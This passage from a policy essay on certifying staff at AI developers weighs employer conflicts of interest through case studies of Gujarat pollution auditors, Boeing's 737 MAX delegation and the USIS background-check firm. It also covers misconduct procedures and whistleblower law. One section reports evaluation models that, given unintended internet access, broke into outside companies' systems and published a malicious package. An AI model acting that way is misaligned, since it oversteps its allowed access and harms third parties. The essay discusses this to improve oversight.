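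Some of the warnings have outside support. Hacktron said its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to get into employees' accounts and reach the main repository. In 2023 an outsider took details of the GPT-4 model, although OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later gave some board members a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company.

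The claim about motive is weaker, since the employees were inferring what their managers cared about. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, expressed a similar view under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. By his account, C is very high for every company in the industry, and a company might therefore leave its secrets poorly protected even if it cares about theft. It might also have underestimated the danger to itself.

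Either explanation counts against certification by the employer, because these warnings were about theft, where the employer's interest is closest to the public's. If leaders were slow to pay for security that protected their own company, they would probably be slower to refuse to certify a valuable researcher in order to protect the public. Some of the warnings also reached the board, so a director's signature would not have been enough unless the director was prepared to act.

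OpenAI has since made some large sacrifices for safety. In August a senior product executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters's sources. The company has also paused internal training and held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, and it acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases. It therefore cares about more than the next launch. But it took these steps after learning from the Hugging Face attack how much an incident could harm it, whereas a certifier has to refuse people before anything has happened.

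### The employer's best case

An employer can reasonably answer that it knows the engineer and her work better than any outsider could. Her manager may know that the logging software was faulty that week and that she is otherwise the most careful person on the team. A regulator who saw only two missing logs might refuse her a certificate, and the public would lose a good engineer for no benefit. Even with the right priorities, a poorly informed outsider could easily make worse decisions than a well-informed employer whose priorities are somewhat selfish.

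The employer also bears losses. With the numbers above, it would refuse a certificate to anyone whose chance of causing serious harm was over 2.5%, even if no law required it to. It would also choose to restrict the engineer, because the restriction saves it money.

These are strong reasons to have the employer gather the evidence and decide on most of the 400 people, but weaker reasons to let it make the final decision on everyone. The manager can tell another decision-maker about the faulty software, but he can't easily disregard his bonus when he makes the decision himself. Some of what he knows won't fit into a file, such as a feeling that she has become careless since the spring, but a signatory from another team could ask him about it.

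Separating the two jobs has a drawback: a manager who knows that somebody else will decide may leave out information that could make him lose his engineer. The company can reduce this problem by having him sign a statement that he has omitted nothing relevant, and by checking his account against the system's records and what the engineer's colleagues say. The committee would still depend on him to some extent.

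Having others in the company sign the certificate can correct for his bonus, but it gives them no financial reason to consider the $2 billion that other people stand to lose. The committee members and the directors work for the same firm and may own its shares. Some of them will care about strangers anyway, as Drake Thomas evidently does. But the company chooses who sits on the committee, and it could replace a member who refused to certify too many of its best people.

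## What happened when certifiers depended on those they served

The incentive model above uses invented losses and bonuses, but there is real evidence about certifiers who depend on the organisations they serve. Three cases are unusually well documented: environmental auditors in India, Boeing employees who approved Boeing's own aircraft, and a contractor that investigated people for the US government. The Indian case provides the best evidence of cause and effect because it is the only controlled experiment of the three.

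### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported bad readings risked losing a client, and a reputation for leniency could attract new ones.

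The rules included several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The reports were still unreliable, as regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

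The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of the 473 plants subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system. The other 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

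Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. The auditors there had not been warned, so the comparison shows how they normally behaved.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
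| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, but 59% of plants exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, so auditors were hiding roughly two-thirds of violations.

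The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some continued, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported differently depending on who paid them. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than under the old one. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms. An AI developer that tried to solve its conflict of interest by choosing certifiers of good character would be relying on a trait that made little difference in Gujarat.

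Pollution also fell. When the researchers measured it at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower under the new system. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which gave those plants the most to fear from an honest auditor.

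The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of breaking the rules.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers expected some of them to fail on their own. For example, repeat checks would give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if plants could still reward leniency with more work. The auditors' reported readings jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which is some evidence that it had its own effect. But the researchers did not introduce it at random, so another change at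 the same time could have contributed.

A person's fitness is much harder to check than a chimney. The colleges could return to a chimney ten days later and repeat the measurement, but nobody can measure an engineer's honesty that way. Many facts in her file can still be rechecked, such as whether the reviewer really spoke to her former colleagues or how long she left the logs switched off. Repeat checks would therefore be good at catching a certifier who invented or left out facts, but worse at catching one who recorded every fact correctly and then judged her too kindly.

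Honest reports led to cleaner plants only because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had electricity or water cut off at about one plant in ten. If executives at an AI developer could ignore a bad assessment, a more honest certifier would make the records more accurate but do little to change what the company did.

The Gujarat auditors also depended less on the plants they audited than an internal certifier would on her employer. An audit firm that lost one plant as a client could look for another, but a manager who signs certificates at an AI developer gets her whole salary from the company whose launch she might delay.

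### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American aircraft design, but for more than fifty years it has relied on people outside the agency to do much of the work. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives checked parts of a design against the regulations. They were supposed to represent the FAA in this role, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA then reviewed their work, more closely where the risk was higher, and issued the certificate.

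Before 2005, the FAA appointed such representatives individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. That year it created a programme to authorise whole companies, which was fully in place by 2009. Boeing could then appoint and manage its own representatives, who numbered about 1,500. Its managers also handled most communication between them and the FAA. This saved the agency time but made it harder for a representative to raise a concern with the agency directly.

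A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. Boeing also paid the representatives under the earlier system, but they depended on the FAA for their appointment.

The 737 MAX went through this system. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation and concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. Democratic staff wrote the report,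 but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own records and earlier reviews by other bodies.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international review in 2019 found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing had more than thirty representatives for each person in that office.

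The House committee found several cases in which representatives knew something important that the FAA did not:

- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An internal email had warned that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found no real breach of a requirement and made minor adjustments, but nobody told the FAA about the concern.
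- Several representatives knew that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

Boeing disputes part of the first case. One of its lawyers wrote to the committee that the people at the 2013 meeting had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, Boeing would keep using the name internally but describe the system differently outside the company.

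These cases differ from those in Gujarat because the committee does not accuse the representatives of inventing test results. Some of them raised the right questions, but colleagues explained the problem away and the answer stayed inside the company. The same could happen with a staff certificate. A security officer might ask why an engineer keeps switching off the logs, accept her manager's explanation, and sign a certificate that contains no false statement. A regulator who later read it would not learn that anyone had been worried.

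It is less clear how much the representatives' dependence on Boeing contributed to the crashes. The committee argues that better communication might have prevented them, but there is no 737 MAX certified by the FAA alone to compare against. Bad engineering assumptions and commercial pressure also affected the aircraft, and these could have misled independent certifiers too. Experts told a separate committee, appointed by the Transportation Secretary, that requiring Boeing to certify the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer, though a Boeing engineer called that conclusion "utterly incorrect."

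### Surveys on pressure, and the reforms

The most direct evidence of pressure comes from Boeing's survey of its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX certification work. A whistleblower later gave the survey to the House committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Elsewhere the committee writes that the 39% had experienced undue pressure, which is a stronger claim. Even on the weaker reading, a large minority of the people meant to judge independently doubted that they could.

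The regulator's staff had similar doubts about their own agency. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the non-profit MITRE Corporation surveyed the FAA's 7,147 aviation safety employees. Among respondents from the service that certifies aircraft, 54% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately and 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the employees replied, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to reply. However, 71% of respondents thought their immediate manager supported safety.

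The committee also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, including in a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables. An AI regulator with few experts of its own might face similar pressure from a company it depended on for information. Giving such a regulator the right to inspect certification files would not necessarily make the certifiers more independent.

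The FAA had recognised the conflict at Boeing before the crashes. Its investigators had found representatives defending Boeing's interests. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million under the settlement, which also covered many manufacturing problems. The House committee compares this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion over the period when most of the violations occurred.

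Congress kept delegation but changed its rules in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the representatives a large aircraft manufacturer chooses. Managers may not interfere with the representatives' work, and the representatives may speak to the FAA directly. The Act restored part of the older system, in which a representative's position depended on the regulator as well as the employer.

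The Act also required a panel of outside experts to review how such companies manage safety. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against representatives. But managers could still retaliate in some ways, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. The agency had earlier taken over issuing the final safety certificates for individual new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks.

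### The long improvement in air safety

Supporters of delegation can point to one of the best safety records of any industry. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% over twenty years. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, a period with more than ten million commercial flights a year in American airspace. Throughout this time, the FAA relied on company employees for certification work and gave them more of it. Regulators in other countries also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any government office could.

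Aviation's safety record is strong evidence that delegation can coexist with a very high level of safety. Most of the aircraft that manufacturers' employees helped to approve have flown safely for years, so it would be wrong to infer from the 737 MAX that such employees usually certify badly. But the record does not show that delegation caused the improvement in safety. Aircraft technology, pilot training and air traffic control all changed over the same period, and safety might have improved as much, or more, with a larger FAA.

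The record covers only deaths on US airlines, so it also leaves out the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the acting head of the FAA, Dan Elwell, told an audience of foreign regulators that there had been "one fatality in 10 years." This was true of the US airlines he was describing, but it was a poor measure of a certification system whose aircraft fly worldwide. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged its certifiers only by harm to its own customers.

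A run of good years is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a certification system lets through one fatally flawed design every 15 years on average. If such failures occur at random, the chance of nine years without one is about 55%. An AI developer that had certified its staff for three years without a catastrophe would have learned very little about whether its certifiers could prevent one.

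The FAA also meant to delegate mainly well-understood, low-risk work and to keep new and safety-critical features for itself. MCAS was new, and the FAA at first kept the documents on its safety but later handed them to Boeing. The case for delegation is therefore strongest where the work is familiar. At an AI developer, it might support letting managers certify the people who maintain ordinary access controls. The case is weaker for the people who test a new model for dangerous abilities, because an outsider would have few settled standards for checking the decision later.

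### USIS and payment by the file

A developer might try to avoid the conflict by paying an outside company to investigate its staff. The US government did something similar with US Investigations Services (USIS), which became a private company in 1996. Until September 2014, USIS investigated the backgrounds of current and prospective federal workers for the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. Officials used its files to help decide whom to trust with sensitive jobs and classified information.

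The agency paid USIS for each completed file. USIS was supposed to have its own reviewers check that each investigation was thorough before sending the file. The check cost money, delayed payment, and could lead to more work if the reviewer found a gap. If the company skipped it, the agency would receive the file sooner and might never notice.

In a January 2014 complaint, the government alleged that between 2008 and 2012 USIS released about 665,000 files without the full review, roughly 40% of those it submitted. Staff called this "dumping" or "flushing", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Firm that vetted Snowden reaches $30 mln settlement with US*. The government claimed that the company did this to increase its revenue and profits, and that it was paid for work it had not finished.

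Blake Percival, a former USIS executive, sued the company in 2011 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens bring cases on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. The government joined his suit in October 2013, as the Justice Department announced in *US Government Intervenes in False Claims Lawsuit Against United States Investigations Services*. In February 2014, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations*, which also covered allegations that USIS had withheld information from the personnel agency.

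USIS and its parent company, Altegrity, settled in August 2015, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to the Justice Department, the companies gave up their right to collect at least $30 million that they said the government owed them, and in return the government released them from liability under the Act. Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015) reports that they paid no money and admitted no guilt. If the government's count was right, the settlement came to about $45 per file. The commercial damage was greater, since USIS had lost its government contract and gone bankrupt, as Federal News Network reported.

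The case became famous because the company had investigated Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013. This does not show that a proper review would have stopped him. A missing review means only that nobody checked the investigator's work, which may still have been good.

USIS is the closest of these cases to staff certification, because it gathered evidence about people. Its conflict of interest was different from the one in Gujarat. The people it investigated did not choose or pay it, so it had no reason to please them. Its customer, the government, wanted accurate files but paid according to the number of files, which was much easier to measure than their quality.

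Outsourcing alone therefore does not remove the conflict. Suppose the example developer pays an outside firm a fixed price to investigate each of its 400 certified staff. The firm earns most per hour by doing as little as possible on each file, and an investigator who skips an interview will usually have nothing bad to report. The developer may be less inclined to complain than the government was, because a quick, clean file lets an engineer start work sooner. The public would bear much of the risk from these weaker investigations.

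### Warning signs

The three cases suggest some signs that a certifier has stopped making real decisions, though each case is better evidence for some signs than for others.

| Warning sign | Gujarat | Boeing | USIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results bunch just inside the limit | 73% of particulate readings, against 19% on repeat measurement | No comparable figures | No comparable figures |
| Certifiers report pressure | Auditors agreed that the system produced unreliable reports | 39% of survey respondents perceived potential undue pressure | A former executive sued the company |
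| Output outgrows the capacity to review it | Average fee was below the cost of taking the measurements | Delegated tasks rose from 28 to 79, with few FAA engineers to check them | Alleged release of about 665,000 files without full review |

Bunching just below the limit is the easiest sign to look for if the standard contains a number. Suppose a developer refuses a certificate to anyone with three unreported lapses in a year, and its files show many people with exactly two and hardly anyone with three. Managers may be leaving out the third lapse, or engineers who know the rule may be taking great care after their second. Plants in Gujarat could also have been keeping their pollution just below the limit, and Duflo and colleagues could rule this out only because they had the repeat readings. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer would have to compare some files with the original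 system logs.

The British test of fitness and propriety has no pass mark, so it produces no such pattern. A developer could make this kind of checking impossible by writing a standard that relied entirely on judgement. That is a reason to include a few countable facts in the standard, even though judgement has to decide most cases.

Reports of pressure are harder to interpret. Something is probably wrong if 39% of the people who sign certificates say they feel pressed to approve, but if none say so, they may be either free of pressure or afraid to mention it. Boeing's survey suggests that fear of the consequences can be common. At a small company, anonymous answers also may not stay anonymous. With only 40 signatories at the example developer, a manager might recognise who had complained about a particular launch.

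Checking for the third sign requires records of both the work and the time spent on it. The example developer's 500 assessments a year should take about 2,750 hours by the earlier estimate. If staff recorded only 900 hours, they would be spending less than two hours on each person, including any interviews. This could be reasonable if most assessments were simple renewals or if software had collected the evidence. If the company had also doubled its certified staff since the previous year without adding reviewers, an inspector should ask to see which steps the reviewers had dropped.

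Somebody with the authority to act also has to take these signs seriously. Boeing had the results of its survey four months before the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Two of the programme's most senior managers later told House committee staff that they had known about the survey, but they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

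## Responding to misconduct and informing the next employer

Some certified people will break the rules, however careful the certifier is. The company then has to find out what happened and decide whether the person keeps her access and what to tell a regulator and any company that later wants to hire her. The company's interests affect each of these steps, since a thorough investigation may embarrass a manager and a frank reference may lead to a lawsuit.

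### From the alert to the appeal

Suppose the example developer's monitoring software reports that an engineer has copied a model checkpoint to a server outside the protected area. She may be stealing it, or she or an AI agent working for her may have picked the wrong server by mistake.

When an employee is suspected of misconduct, the company should suspend her access within minutes, including the permissions of any AI agents she directs, and keep paying her. Managers will do this more readily if a suspension does not count against the person. After the Financial Conduct Authority clarified in 2026 which suspensions a firm must report, Vixio's *Regulatory Impact Summary* advised British financial firms to train staff in the difference between suspending someone to investigate and suspending someone as a punishment.

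Somebody outside her team should then copy the server logs, her messages and the instructions she gave her agents, before anyone can alter them or an automatic system deletes them. Her manager should not be in charge of this, because he may have told her to use that server.

An employee accused of misconduct should get the allegation in writing, see the main evidence and have a few days to answer it. If the company suspects espionage, it may have to call the police before it tells the employee anything, and the hearing will have to wait. In most cases an early hearing helps the company too. For example, an employee accused of making an unauthorized copy may be able to show that the protected server was full and that the manager on duty approved the copy.

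Someone who neither manages the employee nor led the investigation should decide how to respond to misconduct. The options should include retraining and a restricted certificate as well as dismissal, because people avoid using a penalty that seems too harsh. HM Treasury similarly found that British regulators seldom use their power to attach conditions or time limits to a senior manager's approval, because doing so triggers formal notices that carry a stigma.

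The appeal should go to people who took no part in the decision, and they should be able to correct the factual findings as well as the penalty. An appeal body outside the company would be more independent. Since the engineer would have no access during the appeal, the company should set itself a deadline of perhaps two weeks.

The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reiterates that British firms have to report a breach of the conduct rules to the regulator only if they took certain kinds of disciplinary action over it. A firm that takes no disciplinary action over a serious breach may therefore not have to report it under that rule. An AI regulator would do better to require a report whenever a specified event happens, such as a checkpoint leaving the protected area, whether or not the company punishes anyone.

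S. 5601, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2026, takes roughly that approach. It would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage affecting their models. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would also have to describe how they vet their staff, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. The bill is still a proposal, and it would not cover developers without large defence contracts.

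### Breaking a rule and being unfit

A person can break a conduct rule and still be fit for her job, because unfitness is a judgement about whether the company can trust her with that particular job from now on. For example, an engineer who copies a checkpoint to the wrong server has broken a rule, but if she reports it herself within the hour, she may be as fit as anyone on the team.

Someone can also be unfit for a job without having broken any rule. For example, a careful tester may have moved to a kind of model she does not understand. The company may have to suspend her access, but it should not start a disciplinary case.

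The FCA's guidance on references separates what an employee did from whether it affects her fitness for the job. If she broke a conduct rule but the firm took no formal disciplinary action, the firm should not list the breach under the question about discipline, but should mention it elsewhere in the reference if it could reasonably bear on her fitness. A certification file at an AI company could likewise have one entry for what she did and another for what it implies about her fitness for the job.

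A company should be fairly sure of the facts before it records a breach by an employee, since the record may follow them for years. It can restrict the employee's access over a reasonable concern, even if it is less certain, provided it reviews the restriction soon and does not describe the concern as a finding.

### The misconfigured evaluations of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during tests of their hacking ability, its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using, had noticed.

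One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after identifying the target as real. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 test runs.

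Fortune (2026) led its report with what the models had done. A certifier would have had to ask about the people who set up the tests and those who should have monitored them. Anthropic names no staff and reports no disciplinary action, but it lists precautions that could have helped: checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs during the tests, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards.

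How the company should treat an engineer who set up one of these tests would depend on what her job required. If a written procedure required her to check the connection and she recorded a check she had never made, she lied about a safety measure, and the company should probably withdraw her certificate. If she forgot the required check, she broke a rule, and retraining and a second person's signature on her next few tests might be enough. If no procedure assigned the check to anyone, she did not break a rule.

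In that last case the certifier should look at her manager, who would have let models run without their usual safeguards when nobody had the job of confirming that the environment was sealed. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that each company may have been relying on the other. On the published facts, it would be hard to justify refusing a junior engineer a certificate, and easier to justify asking whether whoever divided up the work was competent to do so.

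The certifier should also consider what people did once they knew. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents by the next day, a Friday, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on the Monday. Whoever stopped the tests deserves credit in the file. But if somebody read one of the April records, saw a real company's database in it and kept quiet, that would be worse than the original mistake.

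If Irregular certified its own engineers, as an outside evaluator probably should, Irregular and Anthropic would each have a reason to blame the other's staff. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on the facts before either judged anyone. Anthropic reports that it conducted its review with Irregular, which was also investigating separately, and that it was discussing an outside review with METR.

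### Blame and candour

In the same post, Anthropic refers to its "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, engineers work out how a failure happened without looking for someone to punish. Certification seems to work against this, because every file names an individual. After an incident, a company under pressure might find it convenient to withdraw one engineer's certificate and leave the faulty procedure unchanged.

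Repairing its procedure could help a company far more than finding a better engineer, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the procedure requires three independent checks, one before the test, one during it and one afterwards, and each catches 80% of misconfigured tests. Only 0.8% would get past all three. If the company carries out only the first check, 20% get past. Replacing the engineer with one who catches 90% would halve that to 10%, while restoring the two missing checks would reduce it to 0.8%.

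Punishment can also make the next failure harder to understand. An engineer who expects to lose her certificate will talk to a lawyer before investigators, and the company may never learn that three of her colleagues routinely skipped the same check.

The FAA can suspend American pilots' certificates, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional, noncriminal violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI developer could likewise promise that staff will not lose their certificates over honest mistakes they report promptly. It could also keep the engineers who study failures separate from the people who decide on certificates.

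The objection is therefore a good one against a company that certifies only its engineers and treats every mistake as a mark against them. It is weaker if the managers who design the procedures also need certificates, because the file on a failed test can then lead to the person who decided to leave out a check. It has almost no force against withdrawing the certificate of someone who lied or deliberately switched off a safeguard, since better procedures do not make such a person trustworthy.

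### Calling a critic unfit

A manager who refuses to certify a critic in order to get rid of her may also deter her next employer from hiring her, because a finding of unfitness looks more legitimate than a dismissal for complaining.

It is hard to judge from outside whether a dismissal for misconduct was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Although Sayidali, Ganz and Koch campaign for stronger protections, they acknowledge that hardly anyone could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

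A certifier must be able to consider allegations of this kind, because someone who bullies her colleagues may stop them from reporting problems. In British finance, new FCA rules on non-financial misconduct, such as bullying and harassment, took effect on 1 September 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that firms should review how they handle such misconduct in fitness assessments and references. An AI company could use the same standard to remove a real bully or as a pretext for removing a critic.

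Written reasons and a review by outside directors would help in individual cases. An inspector could also check whether staff who raise concerns are refused certificates more often than others. Suppose that 20 of the example developer's 400 certified staff raised a safety concern last year, and that the company refused certificates to 12 people, including four of the 20. If refusals had nothing to do with raising concerns, the chance of four or more of those 20 being refused would be less than 1 in 500. The company might have an innocent explanation, but it should have to give one. This test would be useless at a company where only one or two people had ever raised a concern.

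### What the law protects

OpenAI once had a more direct way to keep former employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity unless he signed a lifelong agreement not to disparage it. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

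California's SB 53 now protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

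Sayidali and her co-authors point out that this protection covers reports of danger only if the danger is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects someone who reports that the developer has violated SB 53 itself, for instance by departing from its published safety framework. Staff therefore have less protection if the framework is vague. An engineer who reports that her manager told her to switch off the logs, for example, would be safer if the framework promised to keep logs.

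A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a danger. The danger would have to be "substantial and specific" but would not need to be catastrophic. Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026).

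The bill has been stuck in committee for most of the time since it was introduced. Senator Chuck Grassley, its sponsor, and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the original by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November. If the present Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

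Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the Californian law. As introduced in July, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

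According to Sayidali and colleagues, even the strongest of these proposals would leave gaps. The whistleblower bills would stop a company from enforcing a silencing agreement but not from asking people to sign one, and employees who don't know the agreement is void may obey it anyway. American securities regulators already treat the mere use of such agreements as a violation, and one company paid an $18 million penalty in the 2024 fiscal year. The bills also do not clearly prevent a company from taking back equity.

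That last gap would matter for certification. If a refused certificate ended an engineer's job shortly before a large block of her shares vested, a developer could use the threat of refusal to put financial pressure on her without mentioning the shares. It could remove suspicion of this by letting shares continue to vest while she appealed, unless it had found serious misconduct.

### British references

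Dismissing someone for misconduct protects the company, but the next employer may know nothing about it. British financial firms have to share this information through regulatory references, which a firm collects before it certifies someone. The prescribed form covers the six years before the request. On it, the old firm must disclose any disciplinary action for breaches of the conduct rules and anything else it reasonably considers relevant to the person's fitness.

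The old firm must also correct the reference if it later learns something that would have changed its answers. Suppose a trader leaves a bank in March with a clean reference, and in October an audit shows that she hid losses. The bank has to find out where she works now and send a revised reference. A one-off check at hiring would miss this. At an AI company, misconduct could take even longer to discover, since evidence of a copied file may go unnoticed in old logs for years.

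The FCA also expects firms to be fair to the person the reference describes. A firm needs reasonable grounds for believing that the misconduct happened and should normally have let the person comment on the allegation, but it need not show them the reference. In April 2026 the FCA cut the time it expects firms to take to provide a reference from six weeks to four, because firms had complained that slow references delayed hiring.

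The hardest cases involve people who leave while the firm is still investigating. Firms had told the FCA that the form was less useful because it might not bring out damaging information about a candidate. The FCA therefore added guidance that a firm should consider disclosing suspected misconduct if it would be serious enough to mention were it true, the evidence is good enough to matter to the new employer, and disclosure would be fair and lawful. Mere suspicion is not enough, but the firm can finish its investigation after the employee has left. Some respondents still worried about unproven allegations and employment law.

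References from abroad are weaker. Firms told HM Treasury that they struggled to get them, and the FCA accepts that foreign law may prevent a former employer from answering. AI researchers also move between countries, so a British or Californian scheme would give employers little information about someone who had spent five years at a laboratory elsewhere.

### American broker records

The United States keeps a central record of its brokers, many of whom the public knows as financial advisers. A firm registers each broker by filing Form U4 with FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory organisation. The industry funds FINRA, which enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The form covers criminal charges, regulatory action, customer complaints and some financial problems, and the firm must keep it up to date. When the broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to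 file Form U5, which gives the reason, such as "permitted to resign". FINRA publishes much of this information on a free website, BrokerCheck.

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used BrokerCheck to study what happens to advisers with bad records. They collected the histories of about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. Since a disclosure doesn't always mean wrongdoing, they counted only six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including criminal and regulatory offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour.

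About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record. The median payment to customers in these cases was $40,000 and the mean was $550,000, so a few payments were very large. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm, in the same place and year. Roughly a third of advisers with records were repeat offenders according to the 2019 version of the study by Egan and colleagues, or about a quarter according to the introduction to the earlier paper.

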